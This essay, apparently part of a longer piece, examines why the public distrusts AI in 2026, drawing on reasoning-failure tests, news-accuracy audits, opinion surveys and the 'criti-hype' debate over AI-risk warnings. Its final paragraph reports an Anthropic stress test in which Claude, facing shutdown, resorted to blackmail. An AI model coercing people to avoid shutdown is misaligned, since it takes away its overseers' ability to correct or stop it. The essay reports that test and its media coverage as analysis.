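The best-known example in Karpathy's argument, the car wash question, is awkward for part of it because, by his own account, the error was not limited to old or free models. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon user who told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. In the later interview, Karpathy said that Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the most capable models, had also told him to walk, although it could reorganise a code base of a hundred thousand lines.

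Newer models did not reliably do better than older ones, either. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. The five included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old Google model, while GPT-5.2, which Wunderlich counted as top-tier, failed all ten times. People also found the question harder than one might expect, with 71.5% of 10,000 participants correctly choosing driving when forced to pick one of two answers. Wunderlich's company sells tools for making models more reliable, so it had a reason to publicise the failures, but it published the full data.

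*The Model Says Walk* (2026), a more controlled experiment, suggests that models rely mostly on how far away the car wash is and very little on why the user is going there. It measured how strongly seven models favoured "walk" over "drive" at different distances. For a trip to a coffee shop, a model should favour walking less as the distance grows. For the car wash, the distance should make no difference, yet the models' preferences followed a curve of the same shape (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97). When the researchers hid the distance, every model moved towards driving. Changing the purpose of the trip had smaller and inconsistent effects.

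*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same weakness more widely, using 1,145 questions in which numbers and practical details distract from an impossible condition, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol pump. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models scored below 30%. When the team asked about the missing condition without the distracting task, the models usually answered correctly, and a short extra instruction prevented many of the failures. The team deliberately kept questions that models got wrong, so the results do not measure everyday error rates. Companies have also released stronger models since.

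This unevenness, often called the jagged frontier, feeds distrust because the failures are easy to see. Few people can judge whether an agent has reorganised a code base well, but anyone can see that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Someone who assumes that whatever is easy for people is easy for AI (an assumption called human projection) will take the wrong answer as proof that the model can't do anything harder. Better subscriptions make such failures rarer but don't eliminate them, so the view is more accurate about uneven products than about old or free ones.

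### The best systems and everyday products in 2026

By late 2026 the strongest systems were doing original work in science and mathematics. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, had heard well-informed people predict superintelligence within a few years and others, equally confident, predict that models like Claude would never do impressive work in physics. He decided to test AI on a calculation from his old field that he knew was hard because he had once tried something similar. Von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that Anthropic's Claude completed it within about a month of his public challenge. The calculation concerned how particles scatter in a simplified theory that physicists use to develop their methods, and each additional "loop" makes the result more exact and the work much longer. News came the same month that AI had solved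 one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a prize of $1 million.

The products most people use for news and practical information have a more mixed record. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. This fits Karpathy's argument, since people see those summaries without choosing to use AI.

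Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported that many of the answers were accurate and that none repeated the central falsehoods about contested subjects such as asylum support. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* reported in November 2026 that chatbots may also abandon an answer about climate change when the user pushes back.

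*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an older and larger audit published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), found many more problems. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The German broadcaster DW reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other three. All four assistants are available for free, so a person's impression of free AI in 2025 depended a good deal on which one they used.

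Von Hippel's account isn't directly comparable to the audits, because it describes one successful physics calculation, which Anthropic had strong reason to publish, while the audits counted failures across many ordinary answers about news. The 45% figure is also more than a year old and includes faults that few readers would notice and hold against AI, such as a claim credited to the wrong broadcaster. Still, someone who had read only von Hippel's account would reasonably expect very different things from the next AI system they used than someone who had read only the European audit.

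Karpathy didn't estimate how many people belonged to each of his groups, but surveys give some idea. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults polled in May 2026 said they had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes use at work as "widespread but shallow", because workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use it. People with nearly identical jobs can therefore be judging AI from very different experience.

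### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect

If weak products explain the public's low opinion of AI, people who work with the strongest systems every day should rate today's AI much more highly. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups disagreed sharply about the future.

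| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less (US figure: those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

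But the public and the staff largely agreed about what AI could already do, according to Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary. Survey respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

That agreement counts against the simplest form of the view, that people distrust AI because they don't realise how good it has become. On average, Americans seem to know roughly what Anthropic's employees know about today's systems, even if many have only used free ones. They may have learned it from the news. The people who shared the car wash videos may also have been a noisy minority. Karpathy had written that the impressed group takes both the current capabilities and their "slope", or rate of improvement, more seriously, and the survey supports his claim about the slope.

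Experience may still matter in a subtler way. In the last row of the table, which covers people's own work, the staff reported saving much more time. Sacher and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the groups share a theory of how AI affects jobs but differ in their experience of what it can do. A programmer who has watched agents improve every few months can easily imagine the next step, whereas someone who uses a chatbot to tidy emails has seen much less change. The researchers also entered each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The median American's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time savings accounted for more of that difference than anything else.

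A survey of Claude users points the same way. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, 33% of roughly 9,700 users thought AI could already handle between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% said between 60% and 90%, and about 4% said it could do their whole job. The headline is accurate only if nearly everyone in the first group meant at least half. The respondents chose to use Claude, and people who find it useful are more likely to keep using it, so their answers can't show that experience raised their expectations.

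The same caution applies to Anthropic's staff. Many presumably joined because they already expected rapid progress, and they benefit financially if other people expect it too. Their 91% is evidence of what insiders believe, and could easily be too high. The comparison also slightly exaggerates the gap. Between 12% and 21% of the American respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%, but the staff had no "don't know" option and could only skip a question. The American sample came from an opt-in online panel, so it misses adults who don't use the internet.

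American opinion also changed. When the polling company asked a new sample of 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, perhaps because of that month's news from mathematics. If so, people can change their view of AI's future without using a better product.

### Is the free product a fair test?

Critics of Karpathy's argument reply that the free product is the advertised product. OpenAI put an old model behind the voice feature of its most famous product, and Willison thought it natural to assume that "the AI that you can talk to should be the smartest AI". A customer who tries the free version and dislikes it has done what the company invited her to do, and she can't be expected to know that a better version exists.

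The advertisements strengthen the objection because they promoted the everyday uses in which Karpathy thought AI had improved least. Microsoft's football commercials showed Copilot helping ordinary people with tasks such as naming a microphone in a video, and Apple sold the new Siri as a personal assistant. If companies advertised mainly to programmers, their promises would be closer to what the best systems do well.

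Defenders of the view can accept all of this and still argue that a bad experience with voice mode, while good evidence about voice mode and how OpenAI treats the people who use it, is poor evidence about whether a coding agent can find security holes in a bank's software. Anyone who wants to know what AI could soon do to jobs or computer security needs to look at the strongest systems, whatever the free ones are like.

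Cost explains part of the difference between free and paid products. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the estimated value of what Claude produces rises with the amount of computing it uses, and a company can't give everyone an agent that runs for an hour. But cost doesn't explain why a company would leave people to guess which model they are using, since OpenAI could have displayed the model's age on the voice screen for almost nothing.

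The advice to "try the newest model" can also become an excuse that no evidence can refute, because a newer model is always on the way. It is reasonable only when it names a system, a task and a date, as Karpathy's did when he contrasted voice mode with Codex. Someone can then test the claim, and if the named system fails, the claim is wrong. Von Hippel's method works well for people who can use it. They pick a problem they understand well, decide in advance what would impress them, and then test the model on it. Most people have neither a suitable problem nor a paid subscription, so they have to rely on other people's reports, many of them published by the companies they distrust.

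Better products might not reduce distrust. Sacher and colleagues found that, among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But Anthropic's June report found that the Claude users who handed over the most work were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. Both findings could be true if people who use AI heavily expect to do well themselves while others lose their jobs. A worker who switches from a weak chatbot to an agent that can do half her job may think much better of the technology but worry more about what her employer will do with it.

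## The view that distrust is about jobs and control, not performance

An AI assistant that never made a mistake could still allow an employer to dismiss half its staff, or a few executives to decide how millions of people work. If people distrust AI companies for these reasons, better products and more honest advertisements would not reduce the distrust, and might increase it.

This view is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has disappointed people, because a worker who expects AI to take her job usually believes, in line with the companies' boldest forecasts, that it can do the job. Both ideas can be true if employers replace people with software that does the work badly, as Bender and Hanna warn, but then the worker is mainly objecting to her employer's decision.

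If this view is right, we should expect people to worry more about work and power than about errors, and many to turn AI down even for tasks they think it does well. We should also expect the heaviest users to trust its answers more than other people do, but not to be much happier about who controls it.

### What worries people

The largest survey of these worries comes from an AI company. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for its Anthropic Public Record series. Respondents rated how much each of 20 possible harms from AI worried them. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency (becoming unable to think for oneself without AI) 56%, and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority. Anthropic counted everyone who chose at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest of five ratings, so the 64% includes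 a good deal of mild worry.

The fear of dependency seems to have little to do with people's own use of AI. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Most people with this fear don't rely on an AI product, so the fear is unlikely to come from one that let them down.

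On control, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, compared with 43% for independent experts. This result is unflattering to the AI company that published it, but the federal government and international bodies got only 20% each, and state and local governments 19%, so much of the companies' low score may reflect a general distrust of large institutions. The answers are also weak evidence of whether people trust the products. Someone can trust a drug company's medicines and still not want the company to decide which medicines pharmacies may sell.

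In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. Among people who claimed to know a great deal about AI, 64% said no, compared with 29% of those who knew hardly anything. Most of that gap arises because 69% of the least knowledgeable group said they didn't know enough to answer, compared with 27% of the most knowledgeable, so it is weak evidence that learning about AI makes people distrust its leaders. Among those who gave an opinion, 12% of the most knowledgeable felt represented, compared with 3% of the least knowledgeable, though both shares are small and the second is based on few people.

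In a May 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults, large majorities thought that AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power for themselves and to replace human workers (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or to make everyday tasks simpler, so at least some respondents must have believed in both a selfish motive and a generous one.

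The past year's changes in Gallup's yearly survey fit this view well. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade rose from 73% to 79%, while the share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Both changes were larger among adults under 30, with the share expecting job losses rising from 62% to 75% and the share trusting businesses falling from 30% to 20%.

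Fear for jobs may explain the latest turn in opinion, but it can't explain the whole series. Nearly the same share of people expected job losses in 2025 as in 2023, yet the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points. Trust in businesses was also higher in 2026 than in 2023, even though more people expected job losses.

Most of this fear is for other people's jobs. Quinnipiac University found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, while 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Making an assistant more useful does not answer this objection, which is about the labour market rather than how well AI helps people with their own work.

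### Would a perfect product be enough?

Surveys seldom ask people to imagine an AI system that works better than a person, but Quinnipiac University did so in a question about medical scans. Most respondents wanted both AI and a human to read the scans. The 14% who would rely solely on a human are better evidence for the view, because they turned down a tool described as more accurate. (The wording was "a human", so the result doesn't show that people wanted a doctor in particular.) The share who chose only a human was 20% in households with incomes below $50,000 and no more than 10% in richer ones. Some of these respondents may not have believed that the AI was more accurate, in which case their answer was a judgement about performance.

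This group appears somewhat larger in Anthropic's survey. Three-quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own research tasks. If the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth of them considered AI capable and still didn't want it, perhaps because they enjoyed research or worried about what their managers would do next.

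But performance also matters. Across the survey's 14 workplace tasks, people were more willing to accept AI at tasks they thought it did well. If opinion depended only on jobs and control, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. One might even expect the reverse, since AI is most likely to take over the tasks it does well.

Opposition grows when AI would have authority over people. Quinnipiac University found that 80% of respondents would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. In July 2026 researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make any of these decisions without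 human supervision, and between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, didn't want AI involved at all. But neither survey told respondents to assume that the AI would decide well, so someone who expected it to reject good applicants by mistake would have given the same answers as someone who objects to machines judging people.

### Do people who use AI more trust it more?

The best available way to test this view against its rivals is to compare people by how often they use AI. If AI companies lose trust by breaking promises, daily users should trust AI least, because they have seen the most broken promises. If people distrust AI because they have used only weak products, regular users should trust it more, because they are more likely to have found a good one. If the distrust is about jobs and control, regular use should change people's views on those subjects less than it changes their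 trust in AI's answers.

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI. Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Only 2% of daily users had no trust at all, compared with 43% of those who never used it. The simplest version of the overclaiming argument predicts that people who use AI more will trust it less.

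Other surveys found the same pattern. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. After adjusting for education, income, gender and general attitudes to science and innovation, they found that people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.86 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale of support for developing AI. Users scored only 0.26 points lower on a seven-point scale of concern about particular outcomes, such as losing a satisfying job to AI or false recordings influencing an election. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) surveyed 934 people and found that trust rose with frequency of use, and much more steeply with how well people thought they understood AI.

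People's confidence in their understanding of AI can be a poor guide to what they know. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. The researchers then asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and adults overall got 48%. Guessing between two answers would get about half right on average. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concluded that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge.

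This weakens the idea that frequent users trust AI more because they have come to understand it. Their trust may still be well placed, because people can learn from experience that an assistant handles spreadsheets reliably without knowing how it works. To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers would have to ask people how often a particular system is right and compare their answers with its record.

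The table compares frequent AI users' answers with other people's, in per cent. "Integrated users" is Anthropic's term for the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives.

| Question | Frequent users | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least some trust in information from AI (NORC) | 80 (daily) | 20 (never use it) |
| AI will make society better over 20 years (NORC) | 66 (daily) | 19 (never use it) |
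| Worried about job loss (Anthropic) | 54 (daily at work) | 70 (don't use AI) |
| Worried about cognitive dependency (Anthropic) | 46 (daily at work) | 62 (never at work) |
| Worried about AI (Rutgers) | 48 (daily) | 50 (all adults) |
| Government should be involved in AI (Anthropic) | 74 (integrated users) | 71 (everyone) |

The gap is largest for trust in AI's answers and almost disappears for regulation, much as the view predicts. Heavy users may like what AI does for them and still want someone other than the companies to set the rules. But the second row is hard to explain on this view. Worries about jobs and power should show up in opinions about AI's long-term effect on society, yet daily users were far more hopeful about that effect. Integrated users also trusted AI companies more than the general public did. Anthropic suspects that they worry less because they have the outlook of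 early adopters, who tend to be young, male, urban and educated.

Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those with no more than a high school education, although educated people use AI more. Anthropic suggests that using AI every day may reduce this worry by teaching people skills that protect their jobs, or by showing them how limited the systems are. If the second explanation is right, seeing AI fail makes some workers less afraid of it.

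Individuals who use AI often tend to be more positive about it, but the pattern is reversed across age groups. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48% of the younger group expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the older group, many of whom were unsure. Young people are also nearer the start of their careers. Whatever makes frequent users more positive is evidently too weak to produce a positive view overall in the age group most likely to use chatbots.

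### Why more use hasn't meant more trust

If using AI made people trust it, overall trust should have grown along with use. Suppose that 40% of users trust AI and 10% of non-users do. (These rates are invented.) Gottfried and colleagues report that 33% of American adults had used a chatbot in August 2024 and that 49% used one in February 2026. Overall trust should then have been

0.33 × 40% + 0.67 × 10% ≈ 20%

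at the start of that period and

0.49 × 40% + 0.51 × 10% ≈ 25%

at the end. If it stayed at 20%, then trust must have fallen among users, non-users or both. With non-users still at 10%, the rate among users would have dropped from 40% to about 30%.

That drop could occur without anyone losing trust. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 33 use AI, and about 13 of them trust it, as do about 7 of the 67 non-users. If 16 non-users then start using AI, two of whom already trusted it, and nobody changes their mind, 15 of the 49 users trust it, or roughly 30%. The rate among users has fallen only because the new users were more doubtful than the existing ones, and 20 of the 100 adults still trust AI.

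Flat overall trust therefore has two possible explanations. Using AI may not change people's minds, and frequent users may have trusted it from the beginning. Or using AI may increase trust, while something else, such as news about job losses, has been reducing it at about the same rate.

The totals in real surveys have been flat. In Pew's surveys, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly in both August 2024 and February 2026. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in mid-2026, while the share with confidence in AI stayed at 46%, although the parties swapped places. Between its surveys, Pew changed its chatbot question from whether people had ever used one to whether they ever do. That probably didn't inflate the rise in reported use, since people who had tried a chatbot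 once and given up would count as users only under the older wording.

One can repeat the calculation with usage rates that NORC measured. Between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%, and the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. If daily, weekly, occasional and non-users had each trusted AI as much in April as they did in November, the change in usage alone would have raised overall trust from about 43% to 51%. NORC didn't ask about trust in April, but Quinnipiac University's figure for trust in AI's answers barely moved between April 2025 and March 2026. The questions differ, so this is only a rough check, but an eight-point rise should have been visible.

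### Following the same people

NORC concluded that familiarity "appears to build confidence", but its survey can't establish that because people choose whether to use AI. Those who trust it are more likely to start, and those who catch it making mistakes are more likely to stop or use it only occasionally. The Pew survey provides direct evidence of this self-selection, since 45% of people who didn't use chatbots said a major reason was that they didn't trust them to give accurate information. Their distrust came before any use, or is at least a reason they don't use chatbots now. Palm and colleagues' adjustments for education and attitudes to science remove some of the difference between users and non-users, but not any difference in what the two groups thought of AI before the users tried it.

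A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can separate the two explanations. If 15% of new users trusted AI before they started and 40% did six months later, while the rate among people who never started stayed at 10%, the likely cause would be use or something that came with it. If 40% of the new users already trusted AI before they started, the gap would be self-selection. It would help to include people whose employers made them use AI, since they did not choose it. Many workers are in this position, including 31% of those in the Rutgers survey, who said their job required it.

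Most studies that have followed people over time are about trust in a tool. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tracked students who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, first briefly and then for a longer project. Trust more often rose after the first use and fell after extended use. Among the students whose trust had risen at first, 49% reported another rise after the project and 40% a fall. In *Tailored to you* (2026), by contrast, participants who returned for several sessions with a chatbot found it more competent and useful each time, whichever version they talked to.

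The results may differ because a student who is programming learns of an error when the program crashes, whereas mistakes in a pleasant conversation can go unnoticed.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study, is closer to the question of control. Participants rated AI as increasingly reliable, but their ratings of data safety fell from 5.5 in the second wave to 4.9 in the third. People can evidently become more confident in AI's answers while worrying more about what happens to the information they give it. The view predicts this kind of split, but the study measured attitudes to data safety, not to jobs or who runs the companies.

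### People who can check the answers

Software developers use AI more than almost anyone and can test much of its output by running it. Their jobs are also among the most exposed to AI, so both its performance and the risk of job loss could affect their opinions of it.

In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Their main complaint was that answers were almost right, so the code looked plausible and ran but still wasted their time. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that distrust was strongest among the most experienced developers, 20% of whom highly distrusted the tools. This is a problem for the view that distrust is about jobs and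 control, because developers are good at spotting errors and errors are what they mainly complained about.

A year later trust seemed to have soared. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31%. Most of that increase probably comes from a new question. In 2026 developers picked the statement that best described them:

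- 48% trusted AI when they could easily verify the output.
- 16% trusted it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions.
- 16% trusted it for low-risk tasks only.
- 12% did not trust it for most tasks.
- 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

Someone who trusts a cashier only after counting the change would belong in the first group. A developer who distrusted the tools' accuracy in 2025 could have chosen that group's statement in 2026 without changing their opinion. Checking before trusting is a sensible policy for a tool that is usually right, and it is much closer to calibrated trust than blanket trust or blanket distrust would be.

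The share of developers with a favourable attitude to AI tools is easier to compare, and it rose from 60% to 62%. Karpathy dated the large improvement in coding agents to the end of 2025, between the two surveys. If developers cared only about performance, one would expect a bigger rise. Perhaps their standards rose as the tools improved, or perhaps a better agent both helps and threatens people who write code for a living.

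Frequent users were again more positive, with 71% of daily users favourable, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). But in a smaller survey described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), lack of trust in the results was the main barrier to learning with AI for both daily users (38%) and weekly users (47%). Our World in Data cautions that the yearly survey is not a random sample, because people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see it. These frequent visitors may also have mixed feelings about chatbots that answer questions they used to answer themselves.

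### How errors rank among the reasons people give

Gottfried and colleagues asked the most direct question about errors. They gave people who don't use chatbots five possible reasons for not using them, and respondents could choose more than one.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason (%) | Major or minor reason (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested | 60 | 83 |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54 | 78 |
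| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45 | 75 |
| Don't know how to use them | 29 | 55 |
| Others will judge me | 3 | 14 |

Errors rank third among non-users' reasons for not using chatbots, behind a worry about control over personal information, but three-quarters of non-users gave them at least some weight. Jobs were not on the list, so we can't tell whether fear for jobs would have outranked accuracy. Not using chatbots also doesn't necessarily indicate distrust, since a person can trust a product but have no use for it.

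In the Anthropic Public Record, misinformation came third among the harms. Some respondents probably had chatbots' mistakes in mind, and others were probably thinking of people who use AI to spread lies, which is a worry about misuse of a tool that works.

None of the findings above from Anthropic, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, CBS News, NORC, Pew or Rutgers comes from a question about whether AI companies overstate what their products can do. The closest is Quinnipiac's finding that 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, but a company can hide its use of AI without exaggerating how good the AI is. Job loss therefore tops these lists partly because pollsters asked about it, and the surveys don't show where exaggerated claims would have ranked.

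Even a complete list would have limits, because people are often wrong about the causes of their own opinions. In a well-known 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when the researchers asked why, they cited the stockings' quality and never mentioned position. Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI because of jobs may have read about layoffs after a chatbot had already given her a string of wrong answers. Fear of losing a job may also have led some people to look for the errors they complain about.

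## The view that warnings of danger are a form of advertising

Besides promising benefits, AI company executives have warned that AI could put millions of people out of work, help terrorists make weapons and cause human extinction. Many critics regard these warnings as another kind of advertising, because a company that calls its product potentially catastrophic is also calling it powerful. On this view, a user who has just watched a chatbot fail will hear the warnings as a sales pitch.

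Serazio (2026) jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Disappointed users reason in reverse that an AI which can't handle emails can hardly wipe out civilisation. Both inferences are unsafe because AI is better at some tasks than others. Today's failures also can't refute a warning about future systems, so a suspicious listener has little to judge the warning by except the speaker's motives.

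### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Critics usually begin with GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI described the language model but declined to release the full version, because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months, which it called a staged release. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right, but many news reports described an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. A year later, Bender and Koller found that GPT-2 could not add three and five.

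The critics' favourite word for such warnings, "criti-hype", comes from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. His 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, introduced it to describe criticism that accepts a company's claims about how powerful its technology is but turns the hopes into fears. For example, someone who warns that social media companies can control their users' minds is repeating what those companies would like advertisers to believe. Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists, who win attention this way while duller problems go unexamined. Vice, introducing him on a podcast, said people tell you tales of technological ruin "when they're selling something".

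The companies themselves have since become the main target. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This accusation is more serious than Vinsel's because it implies a purpose, whereas a journalist can produce criti-hype in Vinsel's sense just by being credulous.

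In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks.

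On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, saying the model was so good at finding security flaws that defenders needed a head start. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed this on a podcast as "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI then restricted access to a security tool of its own.

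In August OpenAI went further, announcing that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, among other ways. According to the security site OODA Loop, OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached it and needed stronger safeguards before release. Altman may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have noticed how well Anthropic's announcement worked. Either way, his remark was about a competitor, so it deserves as much suspicion as the warning he was criticizing.

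The argument spread again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next ten years at about 10%. Within weeks SMC Spain, which helps journalists find scientific experts, organised a briefing on whether the warnings were a marketing campaign (SMC Spain, *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative*, 2026).

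### Who is supposed to be impressed?

Critics who see the warnings as advertising disagree about the audience. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), thinks the message is that AI deserves a huge share of society's money. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks the warnings are aimed at investors, as well as the press. The claim about investors is somewhat plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations that a modest product could not justify.

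It is less plausible that the companies use fear to win ordinary customers. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, at least some of the companies would probably use it in their paid advertising. Serazio makes the more careful claim that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

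*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) treats legislators as the audience for the warnings. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies protect themselves by talking about future harm instead. European politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes when the warnings of 2023 drew their attention to extinction. The warnings also made the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology. He thinks the executives probably saw that the story worked and pushed it, and he doubts that they agreed on it at a secret meeting.

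Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is, but it can also be a reason to doubt that there is a strategy. Frightening people about one's own product is usually bad for business, so an industry that does it may be doing so because some of its members are frightened. The legislative record is also mixed. The European Union's AI Act kept its rules on discrimination and added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models that weren't in the 2021 proposal. Talk of catastrophe therefore didn't spare AI companies from regulation, at least in the text that passed in 2024.

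Unlike some other critics, Andrew Ng wants more people to use AI. He co-founded the research group Google Brain and now runs a company that teaches AI skills. In *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he writes that "hype about AI's danger has done real damage to trust in our field", and he blames leading companies that compare AI to nuclear weapons to make it seem extraordinarily powerful. He also suspects that some of them want laws that would hold back competitors, such as developers who give their models away.

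Ng's example is a television report on an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, faced with being shut down, resorted to blackmail. Ng writes that skilled researchers had worked hard to push the model into this behaviour, but many viewers came away thinking it happened naturally. He considers such tests important, but objects to how the programme presented the experiment.

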